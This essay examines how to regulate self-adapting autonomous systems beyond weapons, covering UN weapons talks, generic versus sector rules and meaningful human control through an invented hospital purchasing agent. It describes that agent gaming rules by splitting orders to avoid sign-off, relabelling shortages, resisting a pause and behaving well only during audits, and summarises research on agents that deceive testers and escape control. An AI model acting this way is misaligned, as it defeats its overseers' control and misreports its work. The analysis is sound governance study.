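# Governing autonomous systems that change themselves, beyond weapons

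## What a self-adapting system is, and why the debate began with weapons

An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, carries out a task people have given it without needing their input at each step. Examples include autopilots, trading programs, delivery robots and, more recently, AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools and memory so that they can perform multi-step tasks. A self-adapting system is an autonomous system that changes, during use, the rules, memory, tools, parameters or subgoals that determine its later behaviour. It may retune its settings, store notes for later use, write new routines for itself or form subgoals that nobody gave it.

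A system that changes itself is hard to vouch for, because the system an inspector tests and approves in January may have changed by June. Governments have discussed a version of this problem at the United Nations since 2014, almost entirely in connection with weapons that find and attack targets on their own. The same problem arises in flight control, medicine, finance, transport and hospital administration.

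### Automatic, autonomous and self-adapting

A fire sprinkler is automatic. It releases water when heat breaks a glass bulb, and it does nothing else. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous. The owner marks the boundary and wants the grass short, and the mower works out its own path around the flower beds. Suppose the mower gets stuck on the same bank several times, and its software then lowers the steepest gradient it will attempt. The mower has adapted itself, in a small and probably welcome way, because it now responds differently to a slope it has met before.

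Specialists disagree about how to distinguish automatic from autonomous systems. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) draw a sharp line between automatic devices, such as landmines, which only react to a trigger, and autonomous ones, which can change their own internal state without the direct intervention of another agent. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) prefer a sliding scale from simple mechanisms to full moral agents. They also point out that landmines count as autonomous weapons under the definition that the US Department of Defense and many others use.

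The base definition of autonomous systems is the more useful part of Lundgren and Wood's paper for governance outside the military. They wrote it for machines of any kind before adding weapons to it. It covers machine-based systems that, if they function properly, can "identify and pursue (sets of) processes without contemporaneous human input" after activation, where those processes further a goal, task or mission that a human deployer set. The term "machine-based" excludes soldiers and attack dogs. The condition about proper functioning means that a malfunctioning machine still counts as an autonomous system, so rules for such systems still apply to it.

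That second condition matters more for self-adapting systems than Lundgren and Wood seem to have anticipated. They were thinking of temporary faults. But a self-adapting system can change until it no longer furthers its deployer's goal, and without the condition the definition would stop covering it just when someone most needs to apply a rule to it.

### A purchasing agent and its loops

In an invented example, a group of six hospitals buys an AI agent from a software company to order gloves, saline, catheters and thousands of other supplies. The software company is the provider, and the hospital group is the deployer. The group has set the agent the goal of keeping the wards stocked at the lowest cost, using only approved suppliers. The agent may place orders under €10,000 by itself, but a manager must sign anything larger. The agent keeps notes on suppliers and writes its own ordering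 routines, and the provider retrains it once a month on the results of its past orders.

Engineers have had a standard way of describing self-adapting systems since the early 2000s. In 2001 IBM started a programme called autonomic computing, named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and breathing without conscious effort. Computer networks had become too complicated for staff to manage by hand, and IBM wanted networks that would configure, repair, optimise and protect themselves. The basic mechanism is a loop of four steps. The software monitors part of the system through sensors, analyses the readings against a desired range, plans a correction and executes it. All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge, which includes policies that people have written. The operator's job changes from running the system to writing those policies.

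For example, the purchasing agent might find during monitoring that one hospital has six days' supply of gloves left. During analysis, it compares this with the ten-day target and finds that the usual supplier has delivered late twice. It then plans to buy from another approved supplier and executes the plan by placing the order. This changes only the number of gloves on their way to the hospital.

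The same four steps can also change the agent itself. Over three months, the agent records repeated near-shortages. Its analysis suggests that a ten-day reserve is too small, so it plans to hold fourteen days of stock and executes the plan by updating its own ordering routine. The loop is the same except that its last step now changes the agent, which makes the system self-adapting. This difference is easy to miss from the outside because both runs of the loop end in an order for gloves.

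The monthly retraining is a slower loop around the others. The provider runs it, but the data come from the agent's own orders, so the agent's past behaviour helps shape its next version. IBM expected a large self-managing system to contain hundreds or thousands of loops, and these may conflict. One loop in the purchasing agent could raise reserves to prevent shortages while another cuts them to save money.

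### Changing states and changing rules

Taddeo and Blanchard offer a more exact way to say what is going on. They separate a system's internal states from its transition rules, the rules by which it passes from one state to the next, and they take the idea from earlier work by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders. In symbols, a system with fixed rules follows

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_t)$$

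where $s_t$ is the internal state at step $t$, $x_t$ is the input from the environment and $f$ is the transition rule. The purchasing agent's stock count is part of $s$. It changes all day, and $f$ stays put. In a self-adapting system the rule moves as well:

$$f_{t+1} = g(f_t, s_t, x_t)$$

Here $g$ is whatever process rewrites the rule based on experience. Taddeo and Blanchard count a system as autonomous if it can change states, so a rule-based program can qualify. Changing the rules is a further ability, which they call adaptability.

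The distinction depends partly on how one describes the system. One can always combine $s$ and $f$, call the combination a state, and treat $g$ as part of a fixed rule that governs it. Every self-adapting system can therefore also be described as a system with fixed rules. Taddeo and Blanchard's own example raises this problem, because they list the weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts) among its internal states. Yet changing the weights alters how the network responds to every later input, which seems a lot like a change of rule.

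A practical way to fix the level of description is to ask what somebody tested, because test results are evidence about a particular $f$. If the hospital group examined the agent's ordering routine before approving it, anything that alters the routine counts as self-adaptation for the group's purposes, whatever the programmers call it. Adding to the agent's notes counts too. A note that a certain supplier's December deliveries arrive late will lead the agent to place a different order next December from the same stock count, even though the note looks like mere data.

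### Parameters, capabilities and goals

Some rule changes matter much more than others. Lundgren and Wood recommend that a refined definition state whether a system can modify its programming, its approaches or its goals. A slightly different division suits systems in everyday use.

Moving the glove reserve from ten days to fourteen changes a parameter. The agent does what it did before with a different number, and a reviewer can picture the range of possible values in advance. A change of capability is harder to picture. If the agent writes a routine for bidding in online auctions of surplus stock, it gains an ability it did not have when the hospital group approved it, so no earlier test covered bidding.

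The word "goal" can mean either a goal that people set or a subgoal that the agent forms to serve it. The hospital group set the goal of stocked wards at low cost, and the agent forms subgoals such as building up saline before winter. An agent that formed none would be of little use, since the hospital group bought it to work out the intermediate steps. But a subgoal can damage the goal it serves or the controls around it. Suppose the agent's records show that orders above €10,000 wait three days for a signature. The agent might form the sensible-looking subgoal of keeping orders under €10,000 and start splitting large purchases in two. The wards would get their supplies sooner and the goal that people set would be unchanged, but the managers would have lost control over large purchases.

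A change in the top-level goal itself would be more serious, and the monthly retraining makes it harder to forbid than it might seem. The provider retrains the agent on results, and somebody has to choose how to measure them. If the measure is money saved, the agent may come to favour low cost over stocked wards, even though nobody rewrote the instruction that mentions both.

### People in, on and out of the loop

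Discussions of autonomy usually describe the human role with three phrases. A person is in the loop if the system cannot act until that person approves, as when a manager must sign each of the purchasing agent's orders. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself while that person watches and can step in, as when a manager sees orders on a screen and can cancel them for an hour. People are out of the loop if the system acts and nobody can intervene in time, as when the agent places orders overnight with nobody at the screen. US military policy similarly distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which depend on an operator to select targets, from human-supervised autonomous weapons, which an operator can override.

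Taddeo and Blanchard insist on separating autonomy from control, and they seem right to. Autonomy means that a system can work without human intervention. People can still direct even a highly autonomous system, and so keep control of it, by choosing which tasks to hand over and when.

A self-adapting system has at least two loops that people can be in or out of, a distinction the three phrases obscure. A manager could sign every order while nobody looks at the notes and routines that produce the orders. Alternatively, orders could go out unsupervised, but no new routine would take effect until someone had read it. For small orders, the second arrangement may well give the hospital more control. A description of such a system as having "a human in the loop" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which loop.

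### Why weapons came first

Taddeo and Blanchard trace the current debate to 2012, when the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons and Human Rights Watch published a report calling such weapons killer robots. Weapons drew attention before purchasing software did because they raise the question of delegation in its most serious form, whether a machine's process may determine who dies. Relevant law and a diplomatic forum also already existed for weapons. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon, gave diplomats a place to meet.

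In 2013 the parties to that convention agreed to hold informal expert meetings, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A review conference in 2016 set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Self-adaptation came up early in the group's work. Its 2018 report listed self-learning and "self-evolution" among matters for further study, and its 2019 report named self-adaption and the ability to modify goals among possible characteristics of these weapons.

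Governments disagreed about whether the definition should include such abilities. Of the twelve official definitions that Taddeo and Blanchard collected, only the French and the Chinese stressed learning. Under China's 2018 definition, a weapon had to learn and expand its functions beyond human expectations, and be impossible to stop once started. France said the weapons it was defining did not yet exist. Such a narrow definition is convenient for a government because it can denounce the weapons covered while still developing others.

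Lundgren and Wood object on legal grounds to including learning in the definition of an autonomous weapon. States must test and verify a weapon before they field it, and the laws of war forbid weapons whose effects nobody can limit. A weapon that rewrites its own program in the field almost certainly cannot pass such tests. If the definition required learning, every autonomous weapon would be illegal by definition, and there would be no reason to debate which ones to allow. They would keep learning as an optional module of the definition, used to identify the weapons that probably deserve a ban.

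Lundgren and Wood aim this objection at Taddeo and Blanchard in particular, but it applies to them only partly. Taddeo and Blanchard require that a weapon be able to change its internal states, and add that it "may also" be able to change its transition rules. A missile that updates its estimate of a target's position changes its internal states, and no one thinks this alone makes it illegal. The objection is much stronger against the Chinese definition, which requires learning. Still, Taddeo and Blanchard blur the point themselves a few pages later, when they describe their definition as if the ability to change rules were part of it.

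The worry about testing is sound under any of the definitions. The UN's disarmament research institute, which Taddeo and Blanchard quote, made the same point in 2017 when it said that a system that keeps learning after deployment is no longer the system that somebody verified. But the objection to the definition is much weaker for civilian machines. A purchasing agent doesn't have to pass an Article 36 review, so calling it self-adapting doesn't rule it out and only means that its earlier test results may no longer be valid.

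### What the states decided in November 2026

In 2023 the convention's parties gave the expert group the firmer task of formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its" nature (United Nations, 2025). The group was to draft the contents of an agreement but leave open whether it would be binding. After thirty days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair presented the report a week later, according to an automatic transcript of the session, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same session, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes to the text, some of them fundamental, and Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

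The review conference in Geneva ended on Saturday 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed one, but the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. According to the legal news service Jurist, the expert group will do this work in 2027 and 2028, and states will not choose between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is done.

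*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning, the draft text still said states would negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold writes for the newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his disappointment shows. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the same result a significant step forward, though both sides agree that it produced no binding rule.

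### What the weapons definition leaves out

Even a binding treaty would not have applied to the hospital, because the definitions in these talks depend on a single function, selecting and engaging targets. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a leaflet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The expert group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target. The wording agreed in 2026, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, adds that the engagement results in loss of life. They find this too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can also kill. In Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*,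 campaigners worried that the word "lethal" was too narrow and warned of an instrument that would leave some autonomous weapons wholly unregulated.

"Select and engage" could be read very broadly. Lundgren and Wood note that it might cover a propaganda chatbot, which selects people online and engages them in conversation. The purchasing agent also selects suppliers and engages them. The word "weapon" and the scope of the convention exclude it, and rightly so, since rules about civilians and combatants are irrelevant to buying gloves. But the definition divides the risks oddly. It includes a missile interceptor whose software never changes, but excludes an agent that rewrites its own purchasing rules every week, an adaptive flight controller and a trading system, because it sorts machines by what they do to a target, regardless of whether they change. The weapons talks were never meant to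 settle the dispute over whether the excluded machines should fall under general rules or separate rules for medicine, aviation and finance.

Some of the draft rules would still work well beyond weapons. Under the December 2025 draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself. Replacing these with kinds of goods, hours, sites and numbers of orders gives a fair first sketch of limits for the purchasing agent. States should also review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon finds and attacks targets. The July 2026 draft, which ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) discusses, required that the operation of these weapons be predictable and traceable.

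The December draft included a measure directly about self-adaptation, under which states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. The draft does not define "significantly", and the purchasing agent shows why the definition matters. Keeping four more days of gloves in reserve would hardly count as a significant change. Splitting orders to stay under the approval limit surely should, yet it changes no parameter that the hospital group set.

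## Deciding whether rules should follow autonomy or the application

Whoever writes rules for the hospital group's purchasing agent must first decide whether to base them on its autonomy or on the job it does. A generic rule covers any autonomous or self-adapting machine, whatever its job. Sector rules are written for a particular use, like those for aircraft, medical devices and banks. Specialists disagree about which approach works better.

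Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a related dispute over AI models as a choice between regulating the core technology and regulating its uses. Supporters of use-based rules say they leave developers free to experiment without needing licences or having to meet many technical requirements. Supporters of model-based rules reply that putting the burden of compliance on developers lets users apply the technology as they like and helps it spread.

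Rules could also follow autonomy. In the invented example, the same model could answer staff questions in a chat window and, once connected to tools and a budget, order catheters. A rule about models treats both cases the same, a rule about uses depends on what the catheters are for, and a rule about autonomy starts to apply when someone gives the model the budget.

### Common causes of lost control

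People often conflate the arguments for generic rules, though some are much better than others. The best is probably that people lose control of machines for the same reasons, whatever the machines are for. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) list nine technical risks and set each against an assumption that they think the UN's draft text gets wrong. All their scenarios involve armed conflict, but one can test the argument by asking how much of each risk would remain if the system were not a weapon.

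| Risk | How it works | Purchasing agent (invented) | Depends on lethality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box decisions | Operators cannot see why the system chose as it did | Nobody can explain why it dropped a saline supplier | No |
| Immeasurability | Testers cannot measure behaviour they have not thought of | No test covered the auction bidding it taught itself | No |
| Degradation | The world changes, the model does not, and accuracy falls | A merger of two suppliers makes its delivery estimates wrong | No |
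| Lack of understanding of human values | The programmed goal leaves out moral considerations | It treats a shortage in intensive care like one in the offices | Partly |
| Reward hacking | The system raises its score without doing the job | It relabels missing items as discontinued, so recorded shortages fall | No |
| Goal misgeneralisation | In new conditions, the system pursues a different goal from the intended one | It learned to buy cheaply during a glut and carries on in a shortage | No |
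| Specification gaming | The system obeys the wording of a rule and defeats its purpose | It splits orders to stay under the approval limit | No |
| Stop button problem | The system resists shutdown because shutdown interferes with its task | It places a month of orders just before a planned pause | No |
| Deceptive alignment | The system behaves well under supervision and differently afterwards | It respects its limits only during audits | No |

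Of the nine risks, only the one about human values depends on lethality, and only in part. Only the use of force involves weighing civilian deaths against a military aim, but software in any field can leave out things that people care about. For the other eight risks, lethality raises the stakes but doesn't change how the risk arises. In Colijn and Podar's scenario for reward hacking, a system tasked with reducing enemy presence by minimising the sound of gunfire starts attacking construction sites and firework displays. The agent that relabels missing catheters has made the same kind of error, but a stock clerk can usually correct it. Weapons also face enemies who try to fool them. This is rarer in purchasing, although a dishonest supplier may do something similar.

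The mechanisms are general, but Colijn and Podar's scenarios are imagined, and they cite theoretical papers for deceptive alignment and the stop button problem. Their list is therefore better evidence that these problems could happen in any field than of how often they do.

The list also covers learned software in general, not just self-adapting systems. As Colijn and Podar define it, degradation happens when the world changes and nobody retrains the model. Self-adaptation is at least an attempt to remedy that, so a generic rule that discouraged systems from changing would make degradation worse.

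Faults with the same cause may also need different remedies. The hospital group can deal with almost any fault in its purchasing agent by switching it off and phoning the suppliers, but switching off the flight controller is not a safe remedy while an aircraft is in the air.

### Agents that cross sectors, and agents that belong to none

Sector rules depend on a machine having an identifiable purpose. An infusion pump delivers fluids, so its regulator can test whether it does that properly. An AI agent with access to email, a browser and a company card has no fixed purpose, which gives supporters of generic rules another argument.

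The natural reply is that people also work across sectors. A nurse who drives a taxi at weekends needs a nursing registration and a taxi licence, and nobody proposes a general licence covering everything a person does. An agent could likewise come under each sector's rules when it enters that sector.

That works as long as somebody notices when an agent enters a new field. A self-adapting agent may do so by writing itself a routine for a new kind of task, without anyone deciding that it should or telling the regulator. If the hospital group's agent began adjusting infusion pumps to make the saline last longer, it would have moved from purchasing into medicine without anyone applying for approval. This is a reason for a fairly small general duty to detect and report when an agent's work moves into a new field, but a much weaker reason for one body of rules for all fields.

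Some agents never enter a regulated sector. Xu and Borson, in *The Future of Legal and Ethical Regulations for Autonomous Robotics*, point out that smart lights and speakers generally reach the market without prior approval, and that regulators step in if a product proves unsafe. This can be sensible because, as they put it, we accept failures in our iPhones that we wouldn't accept in nuclear power plants. Negligence law still applies, so an injured person can sue over a carelessly designed system that no regulator covers.

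But a serious risk can go unnoticed when it falls between sectors. In the example, nobody has examined the software that determines whether a ward has catheters, although a medical regulator has examined the catheters themselves. A generic rule would help here, provided that it covered systems whose failure could do real harm and exempted the smart lights.

Supporters of generic rules also say that sectors should learn from one another. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) gives an example from the United States. Investigators need some insight into a driverless car's algorithms to explain a crash. No rule required those algorithms to be transparent, even though commercial aviation already had practices for analysing such data. This is a good argument for sharing accident reports, but sectors can do that without sharing the same rules, and each would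 still have to adapt the lessons to its own circumstances.

### Tracking and tracing

The idea of meaningful human control spread to other sectors from the weapons debate. It began as the principle that humans, rather than computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and so be morally responsible for them. Many scholars and policymakers supported the principle, but they had no detailed theory of what it meant.

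Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, since an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little. They draw on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are morally responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in trouble outside and know that helping is right, but still be unable to leave the house because the process behind their actions doesn't respond well enough to reasons. A brainwashed person may act from a process that responds to reasons but isn't their own.

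Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act, so Fischer and Ravizza's requirements become two conditions that the machine and the people around it must meet.

They call one condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. The test is counterfactual, an idea they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. It requires that the system does what people have reason to want now, and that it would have acted differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. They illustrate this with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It made no mistakes, but it worked by detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

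The purchasing agent could fail in the same way. Suppose it chooses suppliers by price, and the cheapest one also happens to be the most reliable. The wards stay stocked and the records look perfect, so nobody learns how the agent is choosing until that supplier starts missing deliveries.

The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them meets the condition, because the same person must understand both. The same could easily happen between the software company that provides the purchasing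 agent and the manager who uses it.

The paper ends by extending both conditions to self-driving cars. A car must obey all the traffic rules and some unwritten driving conventions, but it needn't respond to the laws of war or to the norms between carers and patients. If it cannot deal safely with cyclists, a city can still keep it under control by giving it a separate lane. Tracing may call for new driver training and licensing, based on evidence about whether people can take over when the car signals them to.

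Other papers have developed the idea further. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts it with classical control engineering, which looks at the causal link between controller and machine. Tracking instead concerns how well the machine's behaviour follows the controller's reasons. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* applies the idea to roads, and *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, an interview study with physicians, applies it to clinical decision-support software.

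Nearly all the content of the two conditions changed when they were applied to cars instead of weapons, though their form stayed the same. Somebody has to decide whose reasons count, which reasons, and how much responsiveness is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the answers depend on context, and would expect a care robot to respond more to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. So the theory is generic, but nobody can apply it without knowing the sector. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that the phrase "meaningful human control" also remains vague and contested in law. A statute that simply demanded such control would leave those questions to whoever enforced it.

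Self-adaptation makes tracing especially hard because each new routine or round of retraining can put the purchasing manager's understanding of the agent out of date. Someone would have to update that understanding after every important change.

### Rules that limit autonomy itself

Some researchers want rules to restrict autonomy directly. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) places agents on five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths in the program. At the third, it selects tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes new code and runs it.

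Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from product materials, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and sorted the benefits and harms under fourteen values. Greater autonomy brings both benefits and harms under some of these values, since a more autonomous agent can be more helpful and, if accurate, more efficient. But they found that it only increases the risks to safety, security and privacy. They set their limit at agents that write their own code because, at lower levels of autonomy, developers control which code the agent can use and can block, for example, communication with third parties. An agent that writes its own code can open breaches that its developers did not foresee.

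The two descriptions of full autonomy don't quite match. In the list of levels, an agent is fully autonomous if it creates and runs new code, but in the argument it must do so "beyond predefined constraints". The purchasing agent writes its own ordering routines, so it is fully autonomous under the first description. Under the second, it remains semi-autonomous as long as the approval limit and the list of approved suppliers still constrain it.

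A ban on agents that write and run their own code without constraints is more plausible than a ban on all agents that do so, which would forbid a coding assistant that runs its programs inside a sealed test environment. But the narrower ban depends on whether the constraints hold, which is harder to establish than whether an agent writes code.

Their claim that risk rises with autonomy also rests on examples, since they didn't measure harm at each level. They end with a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing warning systems. The incident is a good reason to have people check machines, but the fault had nothing to do with software writing its own code.

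In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose regulating long-term planners, meaning software that chooses the plan it expects to serve a goal best over a long period. They worry most about reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much reward as possible. If people can withhold the reward, a sufficiently capable system has an incentive to remove their control over it, and to deceive them until it can.

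Testing is unlikely to reveal whether a system would escape human control, because testers have to offer it a chance to escape. A real chance is dangerous, and a system that recognises a fake one has a strong reason to behave well so that it gets deployed. Michael Cohen, the first author, said in an interview with the Center for AI Policy that such tests could work for years on the most advanced agents of the day and then fail on the first agent that recognised them as tests.

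Cohen and colleagues therefore propose banning developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and having governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. In the interview, Cohen presents these measures as provisional, to be relaxed once there is a scientific way to show that such agents are safe. He accepts that the ban would also cover some harmless systems until then.

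A sector regulator couldn't apply such a rule, because the rule takes effect while a developer is building the system, before the system has any use. For anyone who accepts the premise about incentives, this is the clearest case for a generic rule in the dispute. But the rule would cover few systems. The purchasing agent arguably fits the definition of a long-term planner, because it plans for the winter and its provider retrains it on results. The proposal still wouldn't cover it unless its underlying model were far more capable than it needs to be to order gloves.

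*Position* (2025) argues that regulation of AI agents should depend on the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously, which is a more useful measure for ordinary systems. It suits the purchasing agent well because each half of a split order looks acceptable on its own, and only the sequence shows that the agent has avoided needing a signature.

### Building on the rules that exist

Borson and Xu (2022), in *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems*, think that rules should start from the application rather than from autonomy. Cars, aircraft and medical devices already have regulators, with their own staff and procedures, and the same regulators will handle the autonomous versions. Social scientists call this path dependence. Earlier choices make some later ones easier and others harder, even if the harder ones would be better, as with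 the QWERTY keyboard.

In their 2018 paper, Xu and Borson were blunter, calling attempts at a unified theory of autonomous regulation "bound to fail". They also observed that a traffic light responding to pressure sensors is, in some sense, autonomous. If the category includes both traffic lights and passenger aircraft, it is hard to see what a single set of rules could usefully require of everything in it.

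Their later paper compares fields by who regulates, what kind of rule they use and how they enforce it. A rule can prescribe a particular design, set a level of performance or require disclosure. Insurers also regulate in practice when they refuse to cover certain conduct, as do courts when they find it negligent. The table summarizes their account of the United States in 2022.

| | Aircraft | Cars | Medical devices |
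|---|---|---|---|
| Who regulates | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), almost alone | The federal government for vehicles, states for drivers, courts for negligence | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Main kind of rule | Design and performance standards, with non-binding guidance | Mostly design standards with repeatable tests | Requirements that rise with risk, up to clinical evidence |
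| Check before use | The FAA certifies the design, the production process and each aircraft | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles | The FDA approves the device or receives notice of it |
| Likely fail-safe rule | A predetermined action if the link to the operator fails, supported by tests or analysis | Several types of sensor, or limits on where the car may drive itself; state rules on reaching a low-risk condition | Evidence, before approval, that the device fails safely |

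Borson and Xu work out the fail-safe rule only for aircraft and cars. The entry for medical devices extends their account of how the FDA cleared two machine-learning diagnostic tools. The FDA required software verification and performance testing for both tools.

The comparison shows how much the meaning of failing safely can vary between fields. For an aircraft designer, it means an action that the FAA has accepted before the aircraft enters service. A car maker may also have a court decide after a crash that the software should have noticed an inattentive driver. Car approval also varies by region, since a national authority in Europe approves a model before sale, whereas American manufacturers certify their own.

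This is persuasive as a forecast. The FAA has kept a remote pilot in command of every drone because its rules grew out of rules for aircraft with pilots. It is weaker as advice, since path dependence explains why regulators keep an arrangement even when a better one exists.

Borson and Xu acknowledge several drawbacks. A truly new technology may have no existing rules to extend, so courts have to work out case by case what counts as negligent. Regulators used to human operators may insist on having one even where the machine would do better alone. Car regulators also have to learn to trust software engineers, whose profession treats failure very differently.

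Self-adapting systems raise a further problem in all three fields because they change after approval, which weakens the evidence the approval was based on. Regulators who extend their existing rules will keep this weakness. Each can fix it separately, but the fixes would be much the same.

### Human judgment for weapons, no driver for cars

Firlej and Taeihagh show that two US government departments treated human control differently. The 2012 defence directive required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In its 2018 guidance on automated vehicles, the Department of Transportation said that federal vehicle rules would "no longer assume" that a driver is human, or that a human is on board.

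The difference makes sense given what people want from the human in each case. Many people believe that a person should make the decision to kill, even if a machine could make it more accurately, but hardly anyone feels that way about braking. A driver is there to get the car to its destination safely, so if software can do that better, the benefit comes from removing the driver. Firlej and Taeihagh found that American states treated the driver mainly as a temporary safety backup.

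They also distinguish direct control, where a person can steer, override or stop the running system, from indirect control, where people have made the system predictable beforehand through testing, legal review and design. On this view, the two departments disagreed less than it appears.

In cases of "urgent military operational need", a phrase the defence directive did not define, officials could waive the testing and the requirement that a person be able to intervene. The legal review was the only requirement they could not waive. On the civilian side, California required companies running cars with nobody inside to connect them to remote operators who could take over. Firlej and Taeihagh compare this to the weapons policy because both combine a reliable design with a human as the last resort. Among other states, Illinois and Connecticut required a licensed driver in the seat, but Florida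 and Arizona did not.

This history is strong evidence against a generic rule that a human must always be able to take over. It is weaker evidence against generic rules as a whole, because both departments had a similar gap in checking software. A US defence study quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh called conventional testing "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts", and the transport guidance set no detailed requirements for verifying a car's software.

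### A generic minimum with sector detail

One compromise is to set a short list of general requirements and let each sector supply the detail. The two sides are closer to this compromise than they sound. Borson and Xu accept that some matters need rules focused on autonomy, such as fail-safe procedures, validation and disclosure about training data. They also expected even a cross-sector law such as the EU AI Act, then still a proposal, to work through existing standard-setters and certifiers.

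The compromise works only for requirements that still make sense when the sector changes. Requiring a list of every part of the system that can change after approval makes sense for an aircraft, a pump or a purchasing agent. So does requiring a way to reach a safe state, although the safe state varies. A car can pull over, an aircraft has to land first, and the purchasing agent can hand its open orders to a clerk. Requiring that a person be able to take over at any moment doesn't make sense in every sector, as the driverless cars show.

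Even a well-chosen minimum may forbid very little in any one sector, because its wording has to be broad enough for all of them. An aircraft maker might also have to prove the same thing to two authorities in two formats, though lawmakers can avoid this by letting a sector approval count towards the generic requirement.

The hardest problem is enforcement in fields that have no sector regulator. These fields are one of the main reasons for having a generic minimum, but they have nobody to add detail to the rules or check compliance. A generic minimum therefore needs its own authority for these fields, with enough technical staff to do both.

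### Choosing rules for the purchasing agent

One way to choose between a generic and a sector rule is to imagine the system doing a different job and see whether the problem remains. If the purchasing agent bought steel for a shipyard, it could still split orders to avoid needing a signature, so a generic rule should cover splitting. The question of how much saline to keep in reserve would not arise at a shipyard, so a hospital rule should cover it.

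The choice also depends on who can judge how much harm is tolerable. A ward can manage for a week without printer paper but perhaps not for a day without catheters, and an authority on autonomous systems has no special knowledge of this. It can require the hospital group to identify its critical supplies, but people who run wards have to draw up the list.

The choice also depends on whether a competent regulator already covers the work. In the invented example, nobody regulates purchasing software, so the generic minimum has to apply. If the agent starts adjusting infusion pumps, the medical device regulator should take over that part of its work and apply all its usual evidence requirements.

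Finally, the choice depends on whether anyone can test for the danger once the system exists. The hospital group can run a new ordering routine on last year's orders, in a copy of the stock system, before letting it spend money, so a ban on building such agents is unnecessary. If the underlying model could recognise the test and behave differently during it, the case for controls on the developer would be much stronger, and no hospital rule could replace them.

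Generic and sector rules will sometimes seem to conflict. During an epidemic, for example, the hospitals may need gloves from any supplier that has them, while a generic rule keeps the agent within its approved limits. The hospitals should decide how far to widen the list of suppliers. The generic rule should require a person to widen it, so that the agent cannot declare an emergency on its own.

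## Listing what the system can change

A generic minimum could require a list of the parts a system can change. Making that list is also a natural first step for the hospital group, which can't limit, test or undo changes to a part it doesn't know about.

A changeable layer is any part of a system that can change after deployment. For every layer, the list should record who or what can change it, how often it changes, how easily people can see a change, how easily they can reverse it, and what else it affects.

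One way to find the layers is to trace everything the agent used to place a past order. In the invented example, the agent ordered gloves using the group's instructions, a note about a late supplier, an ordering routine, a connection to the stock system and the model itself. Anything that persists from one order to the next and could have changed this one belongs on the list. Staff then identify who or what can change each item. More than one party may be able to change an item, such as a file of notes that managers and the agent both edit.

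### Weights and scaffold

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the layers of an AI agent into the weights of the underlying model and the scaffold around it. The scaffold, which many engineers call the harness, consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Changes to the weights are slower but more stable, and they can improve the agent across many tasks at once. Changes to the scaffold are typically faster and easier to reverse.

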